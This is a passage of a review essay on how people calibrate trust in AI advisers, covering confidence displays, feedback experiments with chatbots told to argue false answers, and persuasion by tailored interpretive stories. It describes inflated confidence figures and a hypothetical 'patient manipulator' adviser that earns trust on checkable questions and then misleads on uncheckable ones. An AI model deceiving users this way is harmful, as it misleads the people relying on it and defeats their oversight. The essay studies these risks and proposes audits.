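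| Intervention | What users did | Calibration, without an AI | Accuracy, without an AI | Reliance on an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Named details favouring the other answer and the likeliest reason they were wrong | Better | Better | Not tested |
| Thinking in bets | Staked up to 10 coins on each answer | No significant change | Better | Not tested |
| Calibration feedback | Answered 20 practice questions, then saw the answers and how their confidence compared with their accuracy | Better | Better | Less under-reliance, no significant change in over-reliance |

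When users think the opposite, they do alone what a second AI adviser does in the debates covered later, and they found this more mentally demanding than the other methods. The bets may have failed because the largest was worth only 5 cents. People who had no intervention had the worst-calibrated confidence, yet they rated it as more appropriate than the thinking and feedback groups rated theirs, so people who need this help may not realise it.

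The further experiment compared 57 people who received the feedback with 60 who did not. The feedback clearly improved people's final decisions, but the evidence that it improved their reliance on the AI is weaker. Under-reliance falls whenever people get better at the task themselves, and the feedback session gave the feedback group 20 extra questions with answers. That group's first answers were already right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. The two groups did not differ significantly on a stricter measure, accuracy in cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed.

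The feedback did make people more likely to settle disagreements with the AI by choosing the more confident answer, their own or the AI's. This worked well when the AI was confident and right, or unsure and wrong. When the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right, people who had received the feedback made more errors than people who had not.

The AI in this experiment was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Its confidence scores were accurate on average, and nobody had a reason to alter them. A company promoting a product, however, can make its chatbot claim 95% confidence every time. Users trained to defer to the higher confidence score would then follow the chatbot more faithfully than untrained users. Calibrating users is therefore a good idea only if someone has already checked the adviser's calibration, which is roughly what Ma and colleagues recommend.

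### Users who misread the adviser

Many chatbots don't state their confidence as a percentage, so users infer it from the chatbot's behavior. Colombatto and Fleming ran seven experiments, each with 52 to 113 people, for *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. Participants watched humans and AI systems make decisions, such as visual judgments, and rated how confident each one seemed. According to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, participants thought an adviser was more confident when it answered quickly or seemed to find the question easy, even when this was not justified.

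Colombatto and Fleming also found that participants thought an AI was more confident than a human when the two behaved identically. This happened for visual judgments and general knowledge, and to a lesser degree for recognising emotions. They traced it to what people already believed about the abilities of humans and machines. It is less irrational than their word "illusion" suggests, because someone who thinks machines are better at a task may reasonably expect a machine to be surer. The user makes a mistake if that belief about ability is wrong, or if they treat a fast reply as separate evidence that this particular answer is right.

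A quick answer doesn't always make a good impression, however. Washington Square News (2026) describes an experiment in which people received the same chatbot answers after two, nine or 20 seconds. They tended to find the two-second answers less thoughtful. By contrast, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) reported that slow responses undermine trust in algorithms' forecasts, but not in people's.

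These findings may be compatible, because an adviser can seem sure without seeming thoughtful. A quick answer to a simple visual question suggests that the question was easy, but a quick answer to a request for advice can seem careless. People's expectations may also have changed since 2020, now that some chatbots visibly pause to "think". Users are reading meaning into a delay that may come from a busy server or from a company's deliberate choice. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* warns that people who equate waiting with quality may trust slower systems too much.

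The length of an explanation can mislead users in the same way. The review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This could partly explain why chatbots that pile up claims are so persuasive.

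### How advice changes the user's confidence

An adviser that overstates its certainty may also leave users overconfident in their own judgments. Koch summarises a later experiment by Li, Yang and others in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence that an AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback reduced it without removing it.

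*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) examined advice from an AI that gave no indication of how confident it was. Participants planned events such as a camping trip and were offered plans that GPT-4 had written in advance. In the first study, 200 people could decide whether to see the AI's plan, and they asked for it 81% of the time. People who were confident in their own planning asked less often and copied less, while people who were confident in the AI asked more often and copied more.

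The second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or not, so it gives better evidence of the advice's effect. The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each of the AI's plans. People who saw these plans included 17.9% of the removed steps in their own, compared with 24.7% for people who worked without help. But their plans were more complete overall, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer compared with 43.5%. An adviser with a conflict of interest could leave out the best alternative, making users less likely to think of it themselves.

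Colombatto and colleagues' results only partly support their further claim that receiving advice boosted people's confidence in themselves. On average, people who received advice finished as confident in themselves as people who did not. The groups differed in how closely people's confidence afterwards followed their confidence beforehand (p = 0.042). This suggests that the advice reassured people who started out unsure and slightly lowered the confidence of people who started out sure. The advice had no detectable effect on how confident people felt about a later event they planned alone. Confidence in the AI did rise on average among people who received the advice.

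Fernandes and colleagues found stronger evidence that people using AI overrate themselves, in two studies with 246 and 452 participants that Koch also summarises. With a language model's help, people scored about 3 points above a baseline on logic problems from a law school admission test, but in the first study they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, but this pattern flattened or disappeared. If this holds for other tasks, the users who need their self-confidence corrected are no longer mainly the least skilled.

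Simply making people doubt themselves would be a poor response. Koch cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which people who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities reported examining its output more actively. The survey relied on self-reports and found only correlations, but its results fit the planning study, where confident people copied less.

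### Distorting the displayed confidence to help users

If people predictably misuse a true confidence figure, a designer could show them a false one that leads to better decisions. To test this, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used thousands of interactions to model how people respond to advice, then worked out which confidence figures would produce the best final answers. Across four tasks involving images, text and tables, showing the AI as more confident than it was improved people's final answers, measured by accuracy and confidence.

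The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how an adviser's overstated confidence can help one user and mislead another. Suppose an adviser is 80% sure of an answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a user with no prior view gives the advice half its weight. On the log scale, halving the weight means taking the square root of the odds, so the user ends at 2 to 1, or 67%. If the adviser instead claims to be 94% sure, or about 16 to 1, the same user ends at about 4 to 1, which is the correct 80%. A second user who takes the claim at face value ends up 94% sure of an answer that is right only 80% of the time.

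The distortion therefore helps people who discount the advice but harms people who believe it. It can also stop working if users find out about it and discount the advice more heavily.

Li and colleagues found that an overconfident AI reduced the gain in accuracy, so exaggerating an AI's confidence isn't generally helpful. Their AI was barely better than its users, so pushing people to follow it could help only a little. Unlike Vodrahalli and colleagues, they also hadn't fitted the exaggeration to how people actually used the advice.

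The ethical objection is that the user gets a false confidence figure and doesn't know why. Even if the designer means well, the method is manipulation in the sense used here because it depends on hiding its aim from the user. Li and colleagues warn that where the stakes are high or someone has a vested interest, adjusting confidence to a user's level of trust could lead people into choices that harm them. A seller could use the same model of user behaviour to find the confidence figure that produces the most sales.

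A defender of inflating the figure could reply that an honest figure also has predictable effects, and that a designer who shows it knowing people will underuse it is choosing worse decisions for them. This argument is serious when the designer and the user want the same thing, as a hospital and its radiologists normally do. It is much weaker for a commercial chatbot, because users can't check whether the company inflated the figure for their benefit or its own.

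Leaving out confidence figures avoids the deception but gives up a potentially useful signal. That loss seemed small in Ma and colleagues' first study, where showing accurate confidence scores reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, with no significant change in accuracy. Li and colleagues would rather make the figures accurate and help users understand them, and they call for regulation to encourage this. Regulators could check an adviser's calibration fairly easily where answers are plainly right or wrong.

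## Do people learn from experience which AI advisers to trust?

People who use the same adviser repeatedly could learn how much to trust it, even if no regulator checks it. In experiments they do learn, sometimes quickly, but mostly when someone tells them afterwards which advice was right. Outside the laboratory, people often find this out late or not at all.

### Five conversations with one adviser

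Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on whether people learn from experience which AI advisers to trust. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to say which would be smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size. In the first experiment, students got 49% right, no better than guessing.

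Participants then discussed five of these questions with a chatbot and could change their answers. The instructions warned them that the chatbot might not always be correct, but not that the researchers had assigned it an answer to argue for. Depending on the group, the assigned answer was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, the chatbot always contradicted the participant's first answer.

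In the first experiment, 123 students were told the right answer after each conversation, and the fifth conversation was about a question on which they were very unsure. The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same but without feedback. The third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and made persuasion much harder in the fifth conversation, where the adviser argued for the wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly, with average confidence of 95%. The table shows how often students switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

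| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: student sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: student sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Students learned to discount the bad adviser when they got feedback, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce its influence. In the third experiment, the adviser that had always been wrong was even slightly more influential than the one that had always been right (48% versus 38%), although the difference was not statistically significant.

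The learning was also incomplete. In the first experiment, most students still switched to the adviser's answer when they were unsure of their own, even though they had just seen it fail four times out of four. The researchers estimated that people that unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance.

In everyday life, how often an adviser agrees with a user can be a clue to its quality. Suppose a user is right on 70% of two-option questions and the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the user's. An adviser that is right 90% of the time will agree with the user on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of questions, and one that is always wrong will agree on 30%. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue, which made learning without feedback especially hard. For the first four conversations, they picked two questions each student had got right and two they had got wrong, and every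 adviser agreed with the student on exactly two. The results may therefore understate what people can learn about an adviser on subjects they know well, and they apply more directly to people who ask about things they don't know.

### High trust from the start

People followed the adviser readily from the first conversation, although the researchers had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more as its advice proved reliable.

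The fourth experiment compared the chatbot with human advisers, using American adults recruited online, all of whom received feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. Those figures include conversations in which the adviser and participant agreed from the start. When they disagreed in the very first conversation, before either adviser had a track record, the AI persuaded the participant 83% of the time and the human 50%. The human advisers were fellow participants, and about half the time they had to argue against the answer they had given themselves, so the comparison shows only that the chatbot was more persuasive than amateurs.

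Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in AI rather than gain it. Participants whose AI adviser had been right four times did not follow it significantly more often in the last conversation (90%) than in the first (83%). But most of the early claims were true, while half of the final ones were false, so the two rates are not directly comparable. When the researchers instead used a baseline with the same mix of true and false claims, people followed the AI 74% of the time at first, 90% after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. They had not planned this analysis, and the rise to 90% was barely significant (p = 0.041), but the results suggest that a good record raises trust about as much as a mixed record lowers it. A safer conclusion is that people trust a chatbot before they have any evidence about it, and trust it less only after they see evidence of errors.

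Rapport seems to contribute little to this learning. In the third experiment, some students saw only a hint, a single line stating the adviser's answer. Hints were much less persuasive than conversations overall (17% against 42%). But students who got feedback followed hints more often when the source had been right before (25%) than when it had been wrong (6%). The source's record did not have a significantly smaller effect on hints than on conversations. Students apparently learned whether the source's recommendations were useful.

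A good record helped the AI far more than it helped human advisers. Human advisers who had been right four times won the last conversation 51% of the time, compared with 45% for those with a mixed record. One possible reason is that people don't give human advisers credit for past success. Another is that human advisers lost the benefit of a good record by explaining their answers badly. Even when their assigned answer was right, they made false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, in 35% of conversations. The AI did so in about 5%.

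*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) provides evidence for the second explanation, because its participants saw records without any arguments. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed data from 810. Each participant saw 24 strings of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided whether to count on the ninth being a success. Everyone saw the same strings, but the researchers attributed them to an AI predicting share prices, a person predicting share prices, or dice rolls against a hidden threshold.

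More people counted on another success when successes outnumbered failures than when failures outnumbered successes. The difference was 61 percentage points for the human forecaster, 56 for the AI and 30 for the dice. The gap between the human and the AI was significant in the regression but not in a simpler test. So people give a human's record at least as much credit as an AI's, which makes the poor explanations the likelier reason why the human advisers' records didn't help them.

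The dice result shows that people can badly misjudge how informative a record is. The threshold stayed the same within each string, so past rolls helped predict the next one. If every threshold from one to six is equally likely, then after six successes in eight rolls, the next roll has about a 70% chance of success. Whether a random share will rise tomorrow is close to a coin toss, so eight predictions are little help in judging the ninth. People therefore gave the most weight to the records that were probably least informative, and an adviser could gain a lot of undeserved trust from a short lucky run.

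### Catching a false claim without doubting the adviser

People have some ability to resist false claims even without feedback. In the third experiment, students without feedback switched to the adviser's answer in 81% of early disagreements where the adviser was right and 48% of those where it was wrong. They seem to have noticed problems with many of the false arguments. Yet by the last conversation, the adviser that had made those arguments was as persuasive as the one that had argued for the truth. Similarly, in the coloured-ball game described earlier, people used advice to judge the ball but mostly did not use it to reassess the adviser.

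Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. That would have been sensible, since a disagreement was weak evidence of who had made the mistake. Even when students were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time.

To measure how much being right helps an adviser persuade people, the researchers pooled conversations in which the adviser's track record could not affect the comparison. The AI won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. In the researchers' model, this advantage grew with the user's confidence, from about 1 percentage point for someone 50% sure of their first answer to 17 points for someone 90% sure. Correct hints given without an argument had no such advantage over wrong ones, so an argument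 seems to give people something to test, if they know enough to test it.

Few first answers had that protection. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of them, and just over half of those were right, so about 12% of first answers were both confident and right.

Some of the advantage also came from the AI giving up on the answer it was told to argue for. One question was on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and when the researchers told GPT-4.5 to argue for day 5, it abandoned that answer in 54% of conversations. Without the conversations in which the AI gave up, the overall truth advantage was no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). In the fourth experiment, the researchers dropped the sourdough question and used GPT-5, which did not give up in any of its 702 conversations. Models that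 follow instructions more reliably may be less likely to help users by abandoning a wrong answer.

Human advisers were much worse than the AI at defending falsehoods. They won 65% of final conversations when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a wrong answer, but only 26% when they had themselves rejected that wrong answer. The AI won 78% when it argued for the truth and 63% when it did not, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Many people seem to find it hard to argue well for something they believe is false, but users can't count on a chatbot having the same difficulty.

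The users who resisted best were those with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. For each standard deviation on that scale, the adviser's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower. People who rated themselves more expert in a subject knew more about it but were no harder to persuade. Feedback had a much larger effect than either trait, cutting the always-wrong adviser's success from 48% to 21%. (Advisers that opened with flattery did better, though that correlation doesn't show that the flattery was the cause.)

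Users may follow an AI adviser even after noticing that it is unreliable. Students who received feedback in the first experiment rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still took its advice in the last conversation. They also couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or lying, and rated honest error and deliberate deception almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The distinction matters because an adviser that makes honest mistakes in physics may still give good advice on pensions, but if it has lied about physics, users have a reason to doubt everything it recommends.

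### Learning to read an adviser's confidence

Users could also learn which of an adviser's answers to trust. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can correct for an AI that overstates or understates its confidence. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence percentage. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the percentage was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every group.

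| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Neither too high nor too low | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when the AI was right) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI almost completely, in the sense that they ended up judging it as well as they judged the one without a bias. The researchers describe the process with a simple model:

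log odds that the AI is right, in the user's view = b + w × log odds of the AI's stated confidence

Here b is the user's baseline trust and w is how much the stated confidence counts. After each answer, the user's error is the result (1 if the AI was right, 0 if wrong) minus the probability they had given it of being right. They change b by this error times a learning rate, and change w in a similar way. For example, if a user thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right and it turns out to be wrong, the error is −0.8. With the learning rate of 0.46 that the researchers estimated for such cases in the overconfident group, b falls by about 0.37. The next time the AI makes the same claim with the same confidence, that change alone lowers the user's belief to 73%.

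According to the model, participants also initially treated an AI that claimed to be 50% sure as if it were right about 65% of the time. This fits the high initial trust in the conversations.

People had much more trouble when the AI's confidence was reversed. In the last 20 trials, 44% of that group still judged 60% or fewer of the answers correctly, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. These people mostly ended up ignoring the AI's confidence, even though it was exactly as informative, when read backwards, as the unbiased AI's confidence. People may find it easier to learn that a signal is worthless than that it is reversed.

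These results are more encouraging than those of the city-photograph experiment, in which telling people that an AI was overconfident made them reject too much good advice. Repeated feedback may teach people how large a correction to make, which a general notice can't do. But the lesson was also far easier to learn here. Someone using the best rule could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, and the AI's bias stayed constant and it offered no arguments to distract them. If a commercial chatbot claimed to be 95% sure of everything, users could learn only how often it is right overall, and they would still need feedback for that.

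### Trust that carries over between tasks

People now use one chatbot for many tasks, so they may judge it on one task by how it did on another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with what appeared to be a single AI on three tasks in random order. The researchers scripted it to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. On each of ten trials per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

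For each 10 points higher that people rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the picture task thinking the AI was 85% accurate would therefore start the trip-planning task with an estimate 15 to 20 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task thinking it was 35% accurate.

Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational, because the tasks were unrelated and a rational user would start afresh. That standard seems too strict. If a system fails at grammar, a user has some reason to doubt it on other tasks, and some carry-over is sensible when nobody has said how the abilities are connected.

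Within each task, people changed their minds in the right direction but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule recommends. For a success rate, the recommended change is

change in belief = (result − current belief) ÷ (n + t)

where n is the number of past answers that the user's starting belief is worth, and t is the number of answers seen so far. If a user starts at 70% with the conviction that nine earlier answers would justify, one wrong answer should lower the belief by 0.7 ÷ 10, or 7 points, to 63%. The participants would typically have stopped at 66% or 67%. Their decisions to let the AI answer followed these beliefs, so a user who starts out too trusting keeps handing over decisions for longer than the results justify, even with immediate feedback.

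### What a patient manipulator could do

These findings suggest that a dishonest adviser could succeed by giving good advice where users can check it and misleading them where they can't. This works even against a user who learns perfectly. Suppose a user allows for three kinds of adviser: an honest one that is always right, an incompetent one that is right half the time, and a patient manipulator that is right whenever the user can check and wrong otherwise. The user checks four answers, and all are right.

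| Kind of adviser | Probability before | Probability after four right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 86% |
| Incompetent | 20% | 2% |
| Patient manipulator | 10% | 12% |

The four checks almost rule out incompetence, so the user should expect the next answer to be right 87% of the time, up from 80%, even if they can't check it. But the chance that the adviser is a manipulator has also risen slightly. As the user checks more answers of this kind, that chance will level off at 12.5%, because the honest adviser and the manipulator both pass every check.

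The fifth conversation in the experiments by Jones and colleagues is a partial test of this strategy. In the first experiment, after four right answers confirmed by feedback, a false claim succeeded with 96% of the students who heard one, though there were only 24. In the third, it succeeded with 67% of students who had been confident of the right answer, compared with 38% when the same four right answers had not been confirmed. With about 50 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Feedback therefore seems to have helped the adviser that misled people only at the end, although it cut the success of the one that always misled them from 48% to 21%.

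This is only a partial test because the last question was the same kind as the others. Students had received feedback four times and could expect it again, so they had no sign that the adviser could lie on this question without being caught. A real manipulator would have to gain trust on a subject the user can check, such as grammar, and then exploit it on one they can't, such as pensions. The results on whether trust carries over between tasks suggest that only some of it would. But people trusted the chatbot so readily at the start that a manipulator may need to do little more than avoid losing that trust.

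The experiments also ended after a single deception, so they don't show how long an adviser could keep misleading someone. The lack of any decline when people got no feedback suggests that an adviser could do so more than once. The conversations took minutes, and nobody earned money for being right. Over months of real use, people might become more attached to an adviser, or might learn from a friend or a bank statement that something was wrong.

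A manipulator might not need to know the right answers. In an old stock-tipping fraud, the fraudster tells half of a large group that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall, then writes again only to those who received the correct prediction. If the fraudster starts with 256 people, 16 of them will see four correct predictions in a row. A chatbot could do this with thousands of users at almost no cost, and people readily see skill in short runs of success.

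The natural countermeasure is to check some of the answers that the adviser predicts nobody will check. Users can seldom do this themselves, but an auditor could investigate a random sample of hard questions across many users. If the auditor investigates each answer with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of n false answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% sample and 20 false answers, the chance is 64%. One false answer might be an honest mistake, so the auditor would also need to look for a pattern, such as errors that keep favouring the same product. Such audits would work for fund fees or drug doses, where an expert can establish the truth at a reasonable cost, but would be little use for advice about whom to vote for or whether to leave a marriage.

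## Why might a conflicting interpretation expose a persuasive argument, or fail to?

An auditor can check an adviser's claim about a fund's fees, but an adviser can also mislead people by misinterpreting a record that nobody disputes. An obvious remedy is to show users a different interpretation of the same evidence. Whether this helps depends on how people choose between interpretations, and there is a good argument that they often choose the wrong one.

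### How a false story can beat the truth

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) develops a theory in which the persuader offers an interpretive rule, a stated way of reading the evidence, but adds no new facts. Economists call such a rule a model or a narrative. A user who hears several rules adopts the one that fits best, meaning the one that makes the observed evidence most probable given what the user already believed. The user then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule as if the adopted interpretive rule were true.

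For a fund that is either good or bad, the formulas are:

fit = P(good) × P(record if good) + P(bad) × P(record if bad)

belief that the fund is good = P(good) × P(record if good) ÷ fit

The rule supplies the two probabilities of the record, while P(good) and P(bad) are the user's starting beliefs.

Suppose a fund loses money for three years and then makes money for two. Good funds make money in 60% of years and bad ones in 40%, and the user starts by thinking that the two kinds are equally likely. The true rule is that every year counts. Under this rule, a good fund would produce this record with probability 0.4³ × 0.6² = 0.02304, and a bad fund with probability 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.03456. The rule's fit, which is the overall probability it gives the record, is the average of the two, 0.0288. The user should be 40% sure that the fund is good.

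The seller replies that a new manager took over in year four, so the earlier results should be treated as coin flips when judging today's fund. That rule has a fit of 0.5³ × (0.6² + 0.4²) ÷ 2 = 0.0325.

| Interpretive rule | Fit | Belief that the fund is good |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts (true) | 0.0288 | 40% |
| Seller: a new manager came in year four, so earlier years are coin flips | 0.0325 | 69% |
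| Critic: only the first three years count, and the later gains were coin flips | 0.035 | 23% |
| "It was bound to happen": any fund would have had this record | 1 | 50% |

A user who hears conflicting interpretations adopts the one that fits the data best, whoever offers it and whether or not it is true. Given both the truth and the seller's story, the user adopts the seller's story because it fits slightly better. If a critic then offers another rule, the user switches to that and becomes too pessimistic. This stops the user from buying a fund that is probably bad, but only by luck. If the fund had made money for three years and then lost it for two, the seller could have used the critic's rule, which would again have had a fit of 0.035 and would have raised the user's belief to 77% when the truth was 60%.

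The user's mistake is to treat a near tie as decisive. The seller's rule fits only 1.13 times as well as the truth, so someone who found the two equally plausible beforehand should be just 53% sure of the seller's. A user who averaged the two resulting beliefs, weighted by fit, would be 55% sure that the fund is good. Adding the critic's rule would bring the average down to 44%, close to the correct 40%. Conflicting interpretations can therefore help people who keep several in mind, at least in this example. But they would not help much if one of them was "it was bound to happen", which fits so well that it would outweigh the others and bring the average to 49%.

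In a working-paper version, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) argue that their main results still hold if people average across interpretations. The results depend more on the assumptions that users can't come up with their own rules and don't account for the persuader having designed his rule after seeing the record. Both seem realistic for someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject, but much less so for an expert.

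### Why the persuader can't claim just anything

A rule that changes beliefs a lot can't also fit the evidence perfectly. If the evidence was unsurprising, it gives people little reason to change their minds. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that

best possible fit = 1 ÷ movement

where movement is the largest ratio of new belief to old belief across the possible states. Taking a user from 50% to 100% sure that a fund is good is a movement of 2, so no rule that does this can have a fit above 0.5.

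This limit protects people when their existing rule already explains the evidence well. In one of the working paper's examples, an investor thinks that only 20% of actively managed funds are good. He believes that good funds have high past returns 75% of the time and bad ones 25% of the time. After seeing a fund with high returns, he is 43% sure that it is good, and his rule has a fit of 0.35. A broker then claims that high returns prove a fund is good. Because good funds are rare, the broker's rule has a fit of only 0.2, and the investor rejects it because it fits worse than his own. The broker can raise the investor's confidence to at most 0.2 ÷ 0.35, or 57%. If the investor had started at 10%, no rule could have brought him to the 50% he needs before he will buy.

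The protection is much weaker for a long, noisy record. Any particular run of five results is improbable, so even the true rule has a fit of only 0.0288 in the first example. A user willing to consider any story could be persuaded to feel completely certain that the fund is good, perhaps by the claim that good funds always lose for three years and then recover, while bad ones never do. That rule has a fit of 0.5, but few people would believe it. However, a persuader with more data has more chances to find a story that they would believe.

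More data helps the user only if it is hard to reinterpret. Schwartzstein and Sunderam distinguish evidence that is open to interpretation, which gives the persuader more freedom, from evidence that has only one reading, which takes that freedom away. The fund's results are open to interpretation, whereas a document showing who managed the fund in year three has only one reading.

Persuaders also do better in private. In another of their examples, a broker faces two investors with different starting beliefs. He can sell to both by giving each a different rule, but no single rule persuades both. A chatbot that talks to each user separately can tailor its argument in the same way, unlike a newspaper columnist, who gives every reader the same one.

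### What competition does to the evidence

If two persuaders want opposite conclusions and users will consider any rule, the theory predicts that "it was bound to happen" will win. Its fit is 1, the maximum, so no other rule can fit better, and either persuader can use it to block the other. The user then keeps their original belief, as if they had never seen the evidence. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's trial example, the jury would reach the same verdict as it would have without the evidence that is open to interpretation.

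That outcome still helps the fund buyer, who is 10 points from the truth at 50%, compared with 29 points after hearing only the seller. Competition has removed most of the error but taught the buyer nothing about the fund. Ignoring the evidence would be much more harmful when it is strong and points clearly one way.

A critic who wants the user to reach the right conclusion could do better by telling a false story that leads there. Suppose the critic claims that a bad fund was certain to have this exact record and that a good fund had a two-in-three chance of it. The user then correctly puts the chance that the fund is good at 40%, and the story's fit is 0.83, about 29 times that of the true rule. Any rival story must now fit at least as well to persuade the user, so the seller can't push that belief above 60%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that people who insist on accurate explanations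 are at a serious disadvantage in argument. Their example is a climate scientist who feels obliged to mention that some of the variation in temperature is noise.

Designing an AI critic this way would be a mistake, even if it were effective. The user would hold the right belief about this fund for a false reason, and would apply that reason to the next one. The critic would also be misleading the user, which is what it is supposed to protect people from.

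A story made to fit old evidence may fail on new evidence. In *Good to Great*, the management writer Jim Collins picked 11 companies that had beaten the stock market for 15 years and looked for what they had in common. In his story, the companies changed for the better at the start of those 15 years. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that this story explained three decades of returns eight times as well as one in which the companies' average return never changed. Over nearly 20 more years, the companies did slightly worse than average, and with those years included, Collins's story fits 25% worse than the alternative. But this test is slow. In the fund example, the seller's rule implies a 54% chance of a gain next year and the true rule implies 48%, so one more year would hardly distinguish them.

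### One adviser with a story for every outcome

The conflicting interpretations may all come from the same source. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) studies a persuader who has to speak before the evidence arrives, or who never sees it. In its main example, a politician tells voters before an election that the system is fair, and also spreads a theory that it is rigged. A voter who expects him to win fairly will find the first story more plausible if he wins and the second more plausible if he loses, so the voter considers him the legitimate president either way.

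The same trick works when an adviser gives two rules in advance to a user who is 50% sure that a new fund is good. One rule is that good funds always make money in their first year, while only 20% of bad funds do. The other is that good funds always lose money in their first year because they are investing for the long term, while only 20% of bad funds lose money.

| First year | Fit of "good funds gain early" | Fit of "good funds lose early" | Belief under the better-fitting rule |
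|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.6 | 0.4 | 83% |
| Loss | 0.4 | 0.6 | 83% |

The user becomes more confident whether the fund gains or loses. This couldn't happen if the user interpreted both results by the same rule, because a rule that treats a gain as good news about the fund must treat a loss as bad news. Under a single rule, the average of the beliefs a person might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal their starting belief.

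Aina proves that in cases like this one, with two possible states and two possible results, a user who starts at 50% can be led to any belief after either result. The stronger the user's starting belief, the tighter the limits on what they can be led to believe. These limits are the same whether the rules come from one speaker or several, so collecting interpretations from many chatbots does not in itself protect the user. Users could protect themselves somewhat by choosing a rule before seeing the result, or by asking which rule they would have used if the result had been the opposite.

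### Human advisers and investors

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory on people recruited online. Each investor saw ten years of successes and failures at an invented company that had changed its chief executive once. The investor estimated the company's current chance of success and was more likely to earn a bonus if the estimate was accurate. An adviser sent the investor three numbers: the year of the change and the chance of success before and after it. One third of the advisers did best if the investor's estimate was accurate, one third if it was high and one third if it was low. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had.

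Only the estimate of the current chance of success affected anyone's pay. The other two numbers, the year the chief executive changed and the predecessor's success rate, helped make that estimate look plausible. In the researchers' example, the chief executive changed after year six and the current chance of success is 50%. An adviser who wants a high estimate claims 72%, moves the change back to year three so that more of the good years fall under the new chief executive, and lowers the predecessor's success rate to match. On average, the conflicted advisers in the experiment adjusted their account of the past in this way.

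Investors gave higher estimates when their adviser wanted a high one and lower estimates when their adviser wanted a low one. This happened even when investors knew that their adviser had seen only the same ten years of data as they had. These investors had no reason to defer to the adviser's knowledge, so the interpretation itself must have influenced them.

In a further part of the experiment, 180 investors had to choose between a human adviser's account and a computer's, without knowing which was which. In the first round, the computer gave the true account. Investors chose the human's account 49% of the time, so they picked the true account about as often as they would have by guessing. But one in three of the human advisers wanted the investor to be accurate, so choosing those advisers' accounts may have done little harm.

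In later rounds, the computer always gave the true current chance of success, but its account of the past either fitted the data as well as possible or was random. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's account when the computer's fitted well. This gives some support to the idea that a true claim is more persuasive when it comes with an account tailored to the evidence. The human advisers saw the computer's account before writing their own, and they made theirs fit better when the computer's fitted well. Conflicted advisers also slanted their claims about 5 points less when the computer's account fitted best than when it fitted worst, although the evidence for this is weaker. So a good competing account seems to lead conflicted advisers to slant their claims less, even before the user has read either account.

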